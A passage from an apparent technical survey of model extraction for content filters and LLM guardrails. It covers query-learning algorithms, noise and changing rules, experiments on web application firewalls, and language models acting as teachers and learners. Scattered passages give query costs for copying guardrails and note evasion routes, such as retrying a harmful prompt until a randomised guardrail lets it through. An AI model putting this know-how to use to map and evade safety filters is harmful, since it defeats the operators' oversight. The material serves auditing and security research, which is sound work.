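At ten queries a second, testing the larger hypothesis would take about two weeks for one extra state and nearly five years for two. In their work on lower bounds, Kruger and colleagues say that values of t above 3 are typically infeasible, and that assuming a small limit on the extra states is usually unrealistic. They also say that for larger systems, testing hypotheses usually takes more queries than building them.

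The 40-bit secret string shows why the large number of queries is unavoidable. The hypothesis that allows everything has one state and the target has 42, so t must be 41. The W-method then submits every string of up to 42 bits, about 8.8 trillion strings, which is eight times the number of possible secrets. Some assumption about the target is always needed, because for any finite set of tests, some machine that differs from the target passes them all, as Kruger and colleagues point out in their study of systems with recognisable errors.

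Knowledge about the target can make the set smaller. The same study proves that if an error is always followed by more errors, the tester can cut each input off at the first error the hypothesis predicts. The corresponding rule for the example filter is that a blocked string stays blocked whatever follows it. Cutting inputs off this way reduces the 52 strings for one extra state to 30.

*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) uses the W-method on a finite selection of inputs instead of the whole alphabet. The earlier filter for a ten-word phrase has 11 states and a vocabulary of 100,000 words. If 13 words are enough to represent that vocabulary, testing for two extra states takes about 262,000 strings instead of roughly 10^17. However, the tester would miss a special rule about any word that isn't among the 13.

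The learner doesn't need to know the number of states if it can assume instead that any two states can be separated by an ending of at most h symbols. Kruger and colleagues' work on lower bounds includes a version of L# for this case. It makes no equivalence queries and at most n·k^(h+1) other queries, where n is the number of states and k is the size of the alphabet. On 33 models of real systems where one or two symbols were enough, it generally needed slightly fewer queries than L# with conformance testing. For 100 states and an alphabet of keyboard characters, the upper bound is 1.6 million queries if h = 1 and 210 million if h = 2. But separating some states of the ten-word phrase filter takes nine words, which raises the bound to about 10^51.

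### Tests drawn from a grammar

An auditor of a web filter mainly wants to know whether it stops attacks, so most of the strings in a W-method test are irrelevant. Argyros and colleagues therefore start from a grammar, a set of rules that generates all the attack strings of some kind. To test a hypothesis, the learner computes whether the grammar can generate a string that the hypothesis allows. If it can, the learner submits one such string to the real filter, so each equivalence test takes at most one query.

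If the filter blocks the string, the string is a counterexample, and the learner uses it to improve the hypothesis. If the filter allows it, the auditor has found an attack that gets through, and the procedure ends. The procedure also ends if the hypothesis blocks everything the grammar can generate, and the learner then keeps the hypothesis as its copy of the filter.

Suppose the grammar generates every string containing "ab". The first hypothesis for the example filter allows everything, so the learner might submit "ccccabcc", which the filter blocks. L* uses this counterexample to build the correct three-state copy. That copy blocks every string from the grammar, so the second test needs no queries. Random sampling would have needed hundreds of queries to accept the same copy.

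Argyros and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is incomplete. When it stops, the copy blocks every attack in the grammar, but the filter may still let one through. In the worst case, the filter blocks all the attacks except one long random string, and finding that string takes exponentially many queries. In practice, the copies contained about 90% of the filters' states on average.

These tests also submit only strings that the hypothesis allows, so they can't show that it blocks too much. A learner that guessed "block any string containing both a and b" would pass, because every string containing "ab" contains both letters, but its copy would wrongly block "ba". To check for excessive blocking, an auditor could use a grammar of harmless inputs and submit one that the hypothesis blocks.

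The method needs a good grammar of attacks and a hypothesis simple enough to compare with it. Argyros and colleagues assume that the auditor already has the grammar, and their hypotheses are automata, which are routine to compare with it. Attacks on databases and web pages have to follow the syntax of a programming language, so they are relatively easy to describe with a grammar. A harmful request to a chatbot can take almost any form in any language, so a grammar written for an LLM guardrail would cover only the phrasings its author had thought of.

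## Wrong, random and changing answers: what the theorems allow

L* has no step for rechecking a verdict, so one wrong cell in the observation table can add a state that the target doesn't have or merge two that should be separate. Everything the learner builds on that cell is then wrong. Guardrails can give different answers to the same prompt, make the same mistake every time, or change while someone is copying them. Errors that vary from try to try only multiply the number of queries needed, but repeated mistakes are harder to deal with. These count as errors only if the goal is to copy the stated policy rather than the implemented rule.

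### Fresh noise and majority votes

Suppose the guardrail gives its usual answer to an input with probability p > ½, independently on each try. The learner can then submit every input r times and record the majority answer. Sakakibara (1991) proposed this in *On learning from queries and counterexamples in the presence of noise* as a general way to run existing query algorithms on noisy answers.

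Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2r(p − ½)²). If the learner makes Q different queries, the chance that any of the majorities is wrong is at most Q times as large. Setting this equal to δ gives the number of repetitions:

r = ln(Q/δ) / (2(p − ½)²), rounded up.

The L* run on the "ab" filter made 17 different queries. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, each needs 73 repetitions, for a total of 1,241 queries. With p = 0.55, each needs 1,166, for a total of about 19,800. The number of repetitions per query depends much more on p than on the number of different queries. A 100-state target that reads keyboard characters can take 1.3 million different queries, but at p = 0.7 each still needs only 214 repetitions.

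A learner who knows p can avoid most of these tries by stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead. At p = 0.7, each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds in favour of the leading answer by 0.7/0.3. A lead of seven gives the same guarantee and takes about 17 tries on average.

The learner must also repeat the random samples that replace equivalence queries. For the two hypotheses in the L* run, the sampling tests take up to 369 and 439 inputs at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which brings the total to as many as 825 inputs. If the learner allows a further 5% chance of failure for the noise, it must repeat each input 122 times, which takes up to about 100,000 queries.

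### Errors that repetition can't remove

A majority vote finds the most common answer, which may be wrong. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) call this a persistent error in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*. If a guardrail answers a prompt correctly only 40% of the time, the majority of 73 tries is wrong about 96% of the time, and more tries make a wrong result more likely. In the extreme case, the guardrail always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so repeating the prompt reveals nothing new.

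When persistent errors are random, though, the learner can use related strings to correct them. Suppose that the operator intended the "ab" rule, but the implementation permanently flips the verdict on a random 10% of strings. Under the intended rule, the empty string and "c" are equivalent, so adding the same ending to both always gives matching verdicts. With the flips, the two verdicts differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If the learner tries all 243 five-letter endings, it should see about 44 disagreements between the empty string and "c", 79 between the empty string and "a", and 136 between the empty string and "ab". Each count typically varies by about six, so the learner can easily tell which strings lead to the same state. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez's algorithm, CAPAL, uses a test of this kind.

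*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes an earlier algorithm by Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld that learns automata in polynomial time despite high rates of random persistent errors. It uses only membership queries, but the copy it guarantees is approximate, with fidelity measured on uniformly random strings. Averaging can't recover distinctions that depend on very few strings, such as those between the states of the ten-word phrase filter, because a 10% error rate on the other strings obscures them.

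*Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) gives an algorithm that learns automata exactly from randomly corrupted outputs, without equivalence queries. The algorithm moves through the automaton, receiving an output at every state, and its running time depends on how long a random walk takes to visit all the states. For the ten-word phrase, that would take around 10^50 steps.

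Learners that rely only on averages can correct for random errors because the errors distort averages in a predictable way. If a guardrail randomly flips 10% of its verdicts and appears to block 26% of inputs, the underlying rule blocks (0.26 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 20%. Kearns generalized this into a method called learning from statistical queries, which covers practically every class that theorists knew how to learn efficiently from random examples. The notable exception is parity rules, which Karchmer's attack uses. They test whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd or even. An automaton with 2N + 1 states can carry out any parity rule on strings of N bits, so averages over random strings are not enough to learn even fairly small automata efficiently, as Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*.

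A learner that chooses its queries can avoid this obstacle. To find out whether a position belongs to the secret set, the learner submits a random string, changes the bit in that position and submits the result. Without errors, the verdict changes exactly when the position is in the set. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, each pair still gives the correct answer 82% of the time. With 100 positions and δ = 0.05, 38 pairs per position are enough, or 7,600 queries in total. Persistent errors don't matter here because the pairs all use different strings.

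Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman (2001), in *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise*, developed a general method based on averages over pairs of inputs. They used it to adapt an algorithm for learning DNF formulas, which include policies with "unless" clauses, so that it tolerates random persistent errors. Their result measures fidelity on uniformly random combinations of features, which few real messages resemble. It also can't guarantee an arbitrarily small chance of failure, because an unlucky set of errors could make one rule look exactly like another, and no further query would reveal the difference.

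All these methods need the errors to be random. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) considers errors that can follow any pattern. It shows that when the error rate is large, chosen queries no longer bring the dramatic savings over random examples that they do when every answer is correct.

### Errors and refusals in the worst places

Angluin and colleagues let an adversary choose which membership queries get a wrong answer or "I don't know". The learner gets the same answer if it repeats the query. A guardrail's verdict can be unknown when the main model itself declines a request, because an outsider can't tell whether the guardrail would have blocked it. The number of affected strings plus their total length can be at most L.

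Automata can still be learned with a polynomial number of queries when some membership answers are wrong, provided that equivalence queries are always answered correctly. The learner runs L* as usual and stores every counterexample. If a counterexample contradicts an earlier membership answer, the learner discards all its membership answers, keeps the counterexamples and starts again. It never asks about a stored counterexample again, so each wrong answer causes at most one restart, and L wrong answers lead to at most L + 1 runs.

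Suppose that the "ab" filter wrongly allows the single string "abc". At worst, L* fits all the answers it has received by building an automaton that blocks every string containing "ab" except "abc". The equivalence query must then return "abc", the only string on which this automaton and the correct rule differ. In the next run, the learner knows the correct verdict for "abc" and finds the three-state automaton. The proof for other targets follows the same steps, and it works for any class in which a few exceptions don't make a rule much longer. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez object that counterexamples are often long in practice, and that the learner can meet too many wrong answers while analysing them for the method to be practical.

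Refusals are usually cheaper than errors because the learner can rely on every answer it does get. For the earlier policy with 40 features and ten forbidden combinations, Angluin and colleagues' bounds give these maximums:

| Membership answers | Equivalence queries | Membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 11 | 400 |
| Five refusals | 16 | 600 |
| Five errors | 216 | 172,200 |

But for some classes, each refusal can nearly double the number of queries. Suppose ten yes-or-no settings select one of 1,024 lists, each list has 11 words, and the filter blocks one word from the selected list. A learner can identify the blocked word in 20 queries by querying the ten settings and then ten of the 11 words in the selected list. If it gets no answer about the settings, it may need 11,263 queries, because the blocked word could be in any list. Equivalence queries don't help here unless the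 learner can propose rules outside the class.

Random refusals do less damage, according to Angluin and Slonim's *Randomly Fallible Teachers*. Their learner removes features from a blocked message, as in Angluin's original algorithm. When no shorter message gets the answer "blocked", the learner also tries removing two or three features at once, in case unanswered queries caused it to miss a smaller forbidden combination. If the nearest such combination were more than three removals away, at least 14 of the messages tried would really be blocked, and none of those queries would have been answered. When half of all queries go unanswered, the chance of this happening is less than one in 8,000. The expected number of queries grows in proportion to mn², for m forbidden combinations and n features, compared with mn when every query gets an answer.

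Bshouty and Owshanko (2001), in *Learning Regular Sets with an Incomplete Membership Oracle*, extended the result from forbidden combinations to finite automata, but it doesn't extend to every class. *How Many Missing Answers can be Tolerated by Query Learners?* gives two classes that a learner can identify efficiently when every membership query is answered, but not when some answers are missing. A learner can also pursue a weaker goal and accept any automaton that fits the definite answers. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) describe this version, in which the equivalence query checks only whether the hypothesis is an acceptable fit.

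### The same mistakes, two targets

The results on wrong answers depend on an equivalence oracle that answers according to the correct rule. In Angluin and colleagues' description of their model, membership queries go to a rule with exceptions and equivalence queries go to the rule without them. For a guardrail, these are the implemented rule and the stated policy, respectively. An operator could approximate such an oracle by having people who know the policy look for mistakes in a hypothesis. An outsider who tests a hypothesis on random inputs is comparing it with the guardrail itself, so a mistake such as wrongly allowing "abc" counts as correct no matter how many inputs are tested.

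Someone who wants to copy the implemented rule doesn't need that information, because "abc" is then part of the target. But stable mistakes can make the target much more complicated. The exception for "abc" increases the size of the smallest automaton from three states to seven, and the main term of the L* bound from 36 queries to 196. A hundred random exceptions, each ten letters long, would add a few hundred states.

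Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin’s L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, prove that if a filter's answer on every possible string is subject to a random flip, then with probability 1 no computer program can list exactly the strings the filter blocks. If the flip rate is 1%, the chance that a given program matches the filter on the first n strings is at most 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. There are only countably many programs, so the chance that any of them matches the filter on every string is zero.

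A real guardrail is a program, so its mistakes can't be random in this strict sense, but they may look random to someone who sees only its verdicts. In that case, as with hidden exceptions, copying the guardrail exactly on strings of ten letters would take all 59,049 queries. If the mistakes affected 1% of inputs, a surrogate that ignored them would still have 99% fidelity.

For someone who wants to copy the stated policy, the guardrail's mistakes are noise. Jackson and colleagues explicitly aim to learn the rule without the errors, not the noisy version that the learner can query. If the errors are random, averaging can produce a surrogate that follows the policy more closely than the guardrail does, but systematic errors don't average out. A filter that mistakenly blocks every harmless use of "bomb" gives the same answers as one whose operator meant to ban the word. In Ye and colleagues'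 experiments, an algorithm related to L* removed random errors when they were rare enough but reproduced systematic ones.

Mistakes can also cluster near the boundary between allowed and blocked, where many learning algorithms send their queries. Angluin and colleagues mention an attempt to train a neural network on handwritten digits by asking people to label images the algorithm chose. The algorithm asked about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were too inconsistent to use. *Learning with unreliable boundary queries* models this by allowing wrong or "don't care" answers near the boundary and assuming that typical inputs never fall there. Learning is then possible for several classes, including inputs that satisfy two linear rules at once, but the guarantee doesn't cover borderline prompts.

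### Rules that are probabilities

If a guardrail blocks a prompt 70% of the time, a learner may want to know that figure and not just the usual answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, it can estimate a blocking probability to within α, with a chance of failure of at most γ, by submitting the prompt

ln(2/γ) / (2α²)

times. With γ = 0.05, this is 738 tries for α = 0.05 and 18,445 for α = 0.01. Estimating the probabilities for all 17 strings in the L* run to within 0.05, with 95% confidence in the whole set, takes 1,305 tries each. That is about 22,000 queries, compared with 1,241 to find the usual answers at p = 0.7.

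The learner still needs a way to generalise to strings it hasn't tried. It could assume that the guardrail is an automaton in which each state has its own blocking probability, and combine the results for strings that seem to lead to the same state. It would then need many queries to tell apart states with similar probabilities. For example, distinguishing 70% from 72% takes roughly 18,000 queries of each string.

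Wu (2023), in *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles*, considers a less demanding goal. The learner receives a score from −1 to 1 for each string. The sign gives the verdict and the size gives the confidence. The learner must build an ordinary automaton that preserves the confident verdicts. Estimated blocking frequencies could serve as these scores, so the learner would not need to use thousands of queries on prompts that the guardrail blocks about half the time.

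Fidelity is a misleading measure for these guardrails. If the guardrail blocks a prompt 70% of the time, a copy that also blocks it at random 70% of the time will agree with the guardrail on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of tries. A copy that always blocks the prompt will agree 70% of the time, even though it behaves less like the original. Comparing the blocking probabilities avoids this problem.

### Rules that change

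Old answers become unreliable when the operator edits a word list or retrains a classifier. Suppose the change is gradual, and the verdict changes on at most a share Δ of traffic between one query and the next. If the learner needs m answers to reach an error rate of ε, the rule may have changed on a share of up to mΔ of traffic since the oldest answer. To keep this extra error below ε, Δ must be below roughly ε/m.

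A learner that needs fewer queries can also keep up with a guardrail that changes faster. For a linear rule with 100 features and ε = 0.05, random sampling needs about 2,000 labels, while chosen real-valued queries need about 430. At 1,000 queries a day, random sampling can therefore keep up with changes to about 2.5% of traffic a day, and chosen queries with about 12%.

No learner can keep up if the operator replaces the whole rule too often. Identifying one of the 2^378 policies made of forbidden combinations with 99% reliability takes at least 373 one-bit answers. If the operator switched to an unrelated policy after every 300 queries, no learner could identify each policy that reliably before it was replaced. But the operator would need a supply of unrelated policies that were all acceptable to its users.

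Small edits are easier to tolerate but harder to detect. If an edit affects 1% of traffic, about 300 random inputs will reveal it with 95% probability. If it affects 0.01%, detecting it with the same probability takes about 30,000.

Once a learner notices a change, it can reuse most of its old answers. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that stores all the answers separately from the learning algorithm. When a new answer contradicts an old one, the system can keep the newer answer, delete whatever conflicts with it and restart the algorithm from the remaining answers, without repeating those queries. It can instead keep the most frequent answer, which suits noise better than change.

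Suppose the operator of the "ab" filter starts blocking "cc" as well. None of the 17 strings in the original L* run contains "cc", so all the old answers are still right. Once the learner has "cc" as a counterexample, its table needs 31 different strings, only 13 of them new. Starting from scratch would take more than twice as many queries.

Reusing answers is risky if the learner can't tell which are out of date. If the operator had also stopped blocking "abbb", the stored answer for that string would stay wrong until the learner happened to submit it again. Ferreira and colleagues designed their method for ordinary noise and updates, and exclude changes meant to mislead the learner.

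### Randomness as a defence

An operator could give wrong answers at random to make copying harder. The table shows how this would affect the 17-query run with δ = 0.05, if each try has the same chance of a wrong answer. The middle columns give the number of tries per query, first for a learner who repeats each query a fixed number of times and then for one who stops once one answer is far enough ahead.

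| Wrong answers | Fixed repetitions | Average with early stopping | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 2.2 | 5% |
| 30% | 73 | 17 | 30% |
| 45% | 1,166 | about 300 | 45% |

For the operator, the harm from wrong answers outweighs the delay to the learner. Suppose a guardrail handles a million messages a day, of which 1% are harmful. With 5% wrong answers, it would block 49,500 harmless messages and allow 500 harmful ones every day, while the learner would need only about 38 queries instead of 17. Cutting the learner's query allowance 17-fold would slow it at least as much as making 30% of the answers wrong. A smaller allowance adds no wrong answers, and most honest users would never use it up.

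Random answers also help attackers who only want to evade the guardrail. A harmful prompt that the guardrail allows 5% of the time gets through after 20 tries on average. The operator can prevent this by randomly blocking harmless messages but never allowing harmful ones. But a single "allowed" answer then proves that a message is harmless, so a learner needs at most five tries per message when the guardrail blocks 30% of harmless messages. The whole run takes about 53 queries on average.

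A guardrail could instead confine the randomness to borderline messages, for example by blocking each message with a probability equal to the classifier's score. Clear cases would almost always get the right answer. But an attacker could send the same message 738 times and estimate its score to within 0.05 from how often it was blocked. The earlier linear filter with 40 features could take 138 billion queries to copy from steady verdicts, but only 41 from exact scores. These estimates would be much rougher than exact scores, but they could still show how much each feature contributes, which steady verdicts don't show, so randomness could make such a filter easier to copy.

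The operator could also make the wrong answers persistent by computing them from the message and a secret key. Repeating a message would then reveal nothing new, and making an exact copy could require querying every possible input. But a learner looking for the underlying rule could still average over related messages. With 10% wrong answers, it would need only about 1.6 times as many answers to estimate an average as well as it could with no wrong answers. Any harmful message wrongly allowed would also get through every time. If 1% of harmful messages were wrongly allowed, an attacker would find one after about 100 rewordings and could keep using it until the operator changed the key.

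## Experiments on filters and models whose rules are known

The query bounds describe worst cases, and copying a real target may take far fewer queries. Researchers can test this by copying a target whose rule they already have and checking the copy against that rule. On a set of real web filters, L* used nearly as many queries as its bound allows, and symbolic learning used about a fifteenth as many on average. But most such experiments give the learner help that a chatbot user doesn't get, such as correct answers to equivalence queries.

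### Web filters

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks, often by matching them against regular expressions. Argyros and colleagues took 15 of these expressions from two popular firewalls, ModSecurity and PHPIDS, and converted each into a finite automaton. The automata had between 7 and 179 states and an alphabet of 92 characters. The researchers then tried to recover each automaton both with L* and with their symbolic learner. The table shows five of the 15 filters, along with n²(k + 1), the main term of the L* bound.

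| States | n²(k + 1) | Membership queries, L* | Membership queries, symbolic | Equivalence queries, L* | Equivalence queries, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4,557 | 4,389 | 118 | 3 | 8 |
| 70 | 455,700 | 445,949 | 17,133 | 15 | 115 |
| 135 | 1,694,925 | 1,077,315 | 433,177 | 24 | 4,595 |
| 164 | 2,501,328 | 2,417,741 | 118,611 | 29 | 429 |
| 179 | 2,979,813 | 770,237 | 80,283 | 14 | 1,408 |

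For ten of the 15 filters, the number of membership queries L* made was within 10% of n²(k + 1). On the 164-state filter, it made about 160 queries for each combination of state and character, while L# needed only one to four per combination on the bank cards and network protocols described earlier. Both the algorithms and the targets differ between these experiments. Attack filters look for long patterns, and a test that recognises one stage of a pattern often gives no information about the other stages. The query count for the smallest filter, which has seven states, shows that its observation table grew to seven columns, the most it can need.

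The symbolic learner used about 15 times fewer queries on average, but the saving ranged from 35 times on the smallest filter to 2.5 times on the one with 135 states. In each state, this learner sends every character to the same next state by default and adds exceptions as counterexamples reveal them. That works well when the only exception is a single character, such as "<". If any letter or digit is an exception, the learner may have to discover dozens of them separately. Argyros and colleagues found that the number of states alone didn't predict the saving.

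These counts leave out most of the queries needed to check hypotheses. A program with access to the original filter answered the equivalence queries by comparing the filter's automaton with the learner's, which an outsider can't do. Suppose the learner instead tested each hypothesis on random inputs, using the earlier method with ε = 0.01 and an overall failure probability of 5% divided equally among the tests. On the smallest filter, L* would need at most about 5,600 queries and the symbolic learner at most about 4,200, so most of the 35-fold saving would disappear. On the 135-state filter, L* would need up to 1.1 million queries and the symbolic learner up to 5.7 million. The real totals would be lower, because a test stops at its first counterexample. But random characters almost never form an attack, so the inputs would have to come from a collection that includes attacks. Otherwise the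 learner would probably accept its first hypothesis, that the filter allows everything.

The second experiment used the grammar-based tests described earlier, which take at most one query each. Because the result depends on the grammar, Argyros and colleagues used the filter's own rule, the most informative grammar possible. The symbolic learner made between 81 and 113,714 membership queries and found about 90% of the states on average. On the filter with 179 states, it found only 16, or 9%, and L* did no better. On the other 14 filters, it found an average of 96% of the states.

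The share of states found doesn't measure the copy's fidelity. These tests can't detect harmless strings that the copy wrongly blocks, and the study doesn't report how common such mistakes are. An auditor of a real filter would also have to write the grammar without seeing the rule, and would probably recover less of the rule.

Argyros and colleagues also used related methods on software whose rules they didn't have. They modelled seven programs that convert special characters into a form that is safe to display on a web page, including those used by Twitter, Facebook and Microsoft's Outlook email service. When two models differed, they could confirm the difference by querying both programs. The models for Twitter and Facebook were identical, but the researchers warn that the real programs might still handle some untested string differently.

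The filters in the main experiments suited L* in other ways too. Every target was known to be a finite automaton, gave consistent answers, and could be queried on any string. The alphabet was also small, with 92 characters. With 100,000 tokens instead, n²(k + 1) for the 164-state filter would be about 2.7 billion. The experiments show how many queries L* needs when its assumptions hold, but they can't show whether an LLM guardrail meets those assumptions.

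### Automata that give wrong answers

Ye and colleagues tested what happens when some of the answers are wrong. They generated random automata with 20 to 60 states and flipped the verdict on a random share of strings. The errors were persistent. The learner was a later version of L* by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, which used random strings averaging 99 letters in place of equivalence queries and stopped after 250 rounds at most. Since Ye and colleagues had the original automata, they could measure how often each copy disagreed with the original:

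| Wrong answers from the target | Strings on which the copy was wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

The copy was more accurate than the target only when fewer than about one answer in 400 was wrong. It made about a sixteenth as many mistakes as the target at an error rate of 0.1%, but nearly 13 times as many at 1%.

This is probably because the learner, like L*, treats every answer as correct. One wrong answer can send a transition to the wrong state, and a 99-letter string passes through so many transitions that a single bad one can change a large share of verdicts. The learner also adds states to account for flipped strings that keep turning up in the random tests, and the final copies had about twice as many states as the originals on average. At an error rate of 0.5%, the copies made about seven times as many mistakes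 as the target on test strings averaging 99 letters, but about the same number as the target on strings averaging nine.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues introduced errors that followed a rule. They gave each letter a whole-number value and made the target also accept every string whose values added up to zero or less. (Accepting a string corresponds to blocking it in the filter examples.) A finite automaton generally can't represent such a rule exactly, just as it can't represent the earlier filter that counted a's and b's. The copy ended up further from the original automaton than the target was, no matter how rarely the extra rule changed a verdict.

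Ye and colleagues conclude that the algorithm tries to learn structured noise. However, the copies were also of little use for reproducing the implemented rule, mistakes included. When the extra rule affected about 0.025% of strings, the copy disagreed with the noisy target on 0.021%, so it was hardly better than the original automaton. When the rule affected 1.2%, the copy disagreed with the target on 2.1%, which was worse than the original automaton.

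These error rates are low for a guardrail. A guardrail mentioned earlier wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which are chosen to cause such mistakes. The threshold of one in 400 applies to one algorithm on random automata, and methods that average over related strings can tolerate much more random noise. Still, the experiment shows that a learner designed for perfect answers can turn a small error rate into a large one.

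Errors that change when a query is repeated are easier to handle. Ferreira and colleagues tested L*, L# and two other algorithms on models of 36 real systems with up to 66 states, randomly replacing symbols in the inputs or outputs. With majority votes alone, 79.5% of runs produced a correct copy. Their method for handling contradictory answers, described earlier, raised this to 95.5%. It's unclear how much noise the method withstood, because they give the highest level as a probability of 0.1 per symbol in one place and 0.1% in another.

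In their experiments with majority votes alone, 89% of the tests were part of a search for counterexamples, or about eight for every test used to build a hypothesis. None of the four algorithms was consistently the most efficient, apparently because luck in finding counterexamples mattered more than the differences between the algorithms. Someone copying a guardrail may therefore gain more from a better source of counterexamples than from a better version of L*.

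### Language models as teachers

Some guardrails use a language model to apply a written policy, so the implemented rule includes the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured such mistakes on rules simple enough for the correct verdict to be known. They described each rule to a language model in words and asked it whether particular strings fitted. One rule accepts binary numbers that are multiples of three. An automaton for the same rule supplied the correct answers. The automaton corresponds to a guardrail's stated policy, and the language model's answers correspond to the implemented rule.

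For the multiples of three, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about each string 30 times. On several strings the model was right less than half the time, which suggests persistent errors. A rate measured from 30 tries can easily be off by nine percentage points, so the clear cases are the strings that scored well below half.

Their algorithm, CAPAL, tries to recover the stated policy despite these errors. It relies on a setup proposed by Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024) in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, in which the teacher may answer membership queries incorrectly but always answers equivalence queries correctly. In the experiments, the language model answers the membership queries, and a program with access to the automaton answers the equivalence queries.

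To decide whether two strings lead to the same state, CAPAL uses the test described earlier, which adds the same endings to both and counts how often the verdicts differ. It estimates the share η of wrong answers from a small number of queries. With m endings, it treats the strings as equivalent if the share of differing verdicts is at most

2η(1 − η) + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)).

The first term is the rate expected for equivalent strings, the second allows for chance variation, and α caps the probability of wrongly separating two equivalent strings. In the earlier example with 10% wrong answers and 243 endings, α = 0.05 gives a limit of about 27%, or 64 differing verdicts. This is between the 44 expected for the equivalent pair and the 79 expected for the empty string and "a".

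CAPAL uses counterexamples to correct individual answers from the language model. If an equivalence query returns "abc" as a string the hypothesis wrongly allows, CAPAL records "abc" as blocked, regardless of the language model's answer. It also keeps a tree of the endings that separate known states, so it can resolve most inconsistencies by adding a single new ending to its tests.

The table shows how often three algorithms learned the exact rule when GPT-4o answered the membership queries. The restart method, by Angluin and colleagues, discards its membership answers whenever a counterexample contradicts one of them.

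| How GPT-4o answered | Wrong answers | L* | Restart method | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| After reasoning step by step | 6.8% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| Reasoning, then a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 71% | 68% |
| Reasoning, with similar past examples | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| By writing a program to classify strings | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

More accurate answers helped more than a better algorithm did. CAPAL also saved queries when GPT-4o reasoned before answering, averaging 31 calls per rule compared with 53 for the restart method. When GPT-4o answered directly, the two methods made nearly the same number of calls, about 44 and 46. In the last row, GPT-4o wrote one program per rule and the program answered every query, so both methods needed only one call to the model per rule.

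The differences between CAPAL and the restart method rest on few cases. Chen and colleagues describe a set of 200 automata, but every success rate in the table is a multiple of 1/28, and their 2024 experiments used 28 textbook exercises. If the table also covers 28 rules, CAPAL leads by three rules in the fourth row, and the restart method leads by one in the third. The error rates in the first four rows are the same as in the 2024 paper, so they come from models that are now more than two years old.

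Chen and colleagues also tested an equivalence oracle that sometimes fails to find a counterexample. When it missed up to 10% of the time, CAPAL still typically learned the correct rule in 80% to 95% of runs. Asking the oracle up to four times before accepting a hypothesis brought success close to 100%, since the chance of four independent misses is at most one in 10,000. With a guardrail, though, the misses would not be independent, because a set of test prompts that contains no Welsh will miss the copy's mistakes on Welsh prompts every time.

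CAPAL also needs counterexamples based on the stated policy, which an outsider can't get from the guardrail. Even an operator would have trouble supplying them, because most written policies are too vague to determine the correct verdict for every string. The error rates don't transfer to guardrails either, because counting letters and dividing binary numbers are very different from judging whether a request is dangerous.

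### Language models as learners

A language model can also act as the learner and choose the queries. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 80 hidden automata with two to nine states and a two-letter alphabet. Each model could make one membership or equivalence query at a time and received correct answers. It could make at most twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT, a later algorithm that usually needs fewer queries than L*.

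A model could beat the classical algorithms on a simple rule by guessing well. One hidden automaton accepted every string containing at least one b. Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed that the automaton accepted nothing and received "bba" as a counterexample. It then proposed that the automaton accepted everything, received "aaa", and guessed the rule correctly on its third query. L* took six queries and TTT took nine.

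This approach worked less well on larger automata. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, identified 85% of the automata with four or five states, but no model identified more than 25% of those with eight or nine. L* and TTT identified all of them. When Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on the largest automata, it used about 46% more queries than TTT. The three models that ran without extended reasoning identified none with four or more states.

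To find out why a model had failed, Menaged and colleagues passed the answers it had collected to classical programs that fit an automaton to a fixed set of examples. If one of these programs found the hidden automaton, the model had collected enough information but drawn the wrong conclusion. All six models failed in this way on some automata and collected too little information on others. They also wasted queries as their records grew longer. After about 60 steps, roughly one in five queries made by even the most consistent model had an answer it could already have worked out.

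The design left out two advantages that a language model might have when copying a guardrail. The first is the ability to run code. L* is a short program, so an agent that can write and run it doesn't need to keep track of an observation table itself. The second is knowledge of what people are likely to forbid, which could let a model guess much of a typical content policy before making any queries. That knowledge doesn't help with random automata because their rules have no meaning.

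However, the experiment let the models make equivalence queries, and on 92.5% of the automata, Gemini 3.1 Pro made more of them than the automaton had states, which the classical algorithms never do. With a real guardrail, it would have to replace each equivalence query with many prompts. All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so their success rates don't show what the newest models can do.

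### Clinical models rebuilt from queries

In a later experiment, a newer model that could run code did much better on a different kind of target. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to describe models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight such models on data from a large clinical trial, using four methods that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. They then made three copies of each model and added one deliberate flaw to each copy. Some flaws made the predicted risk too low for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point.

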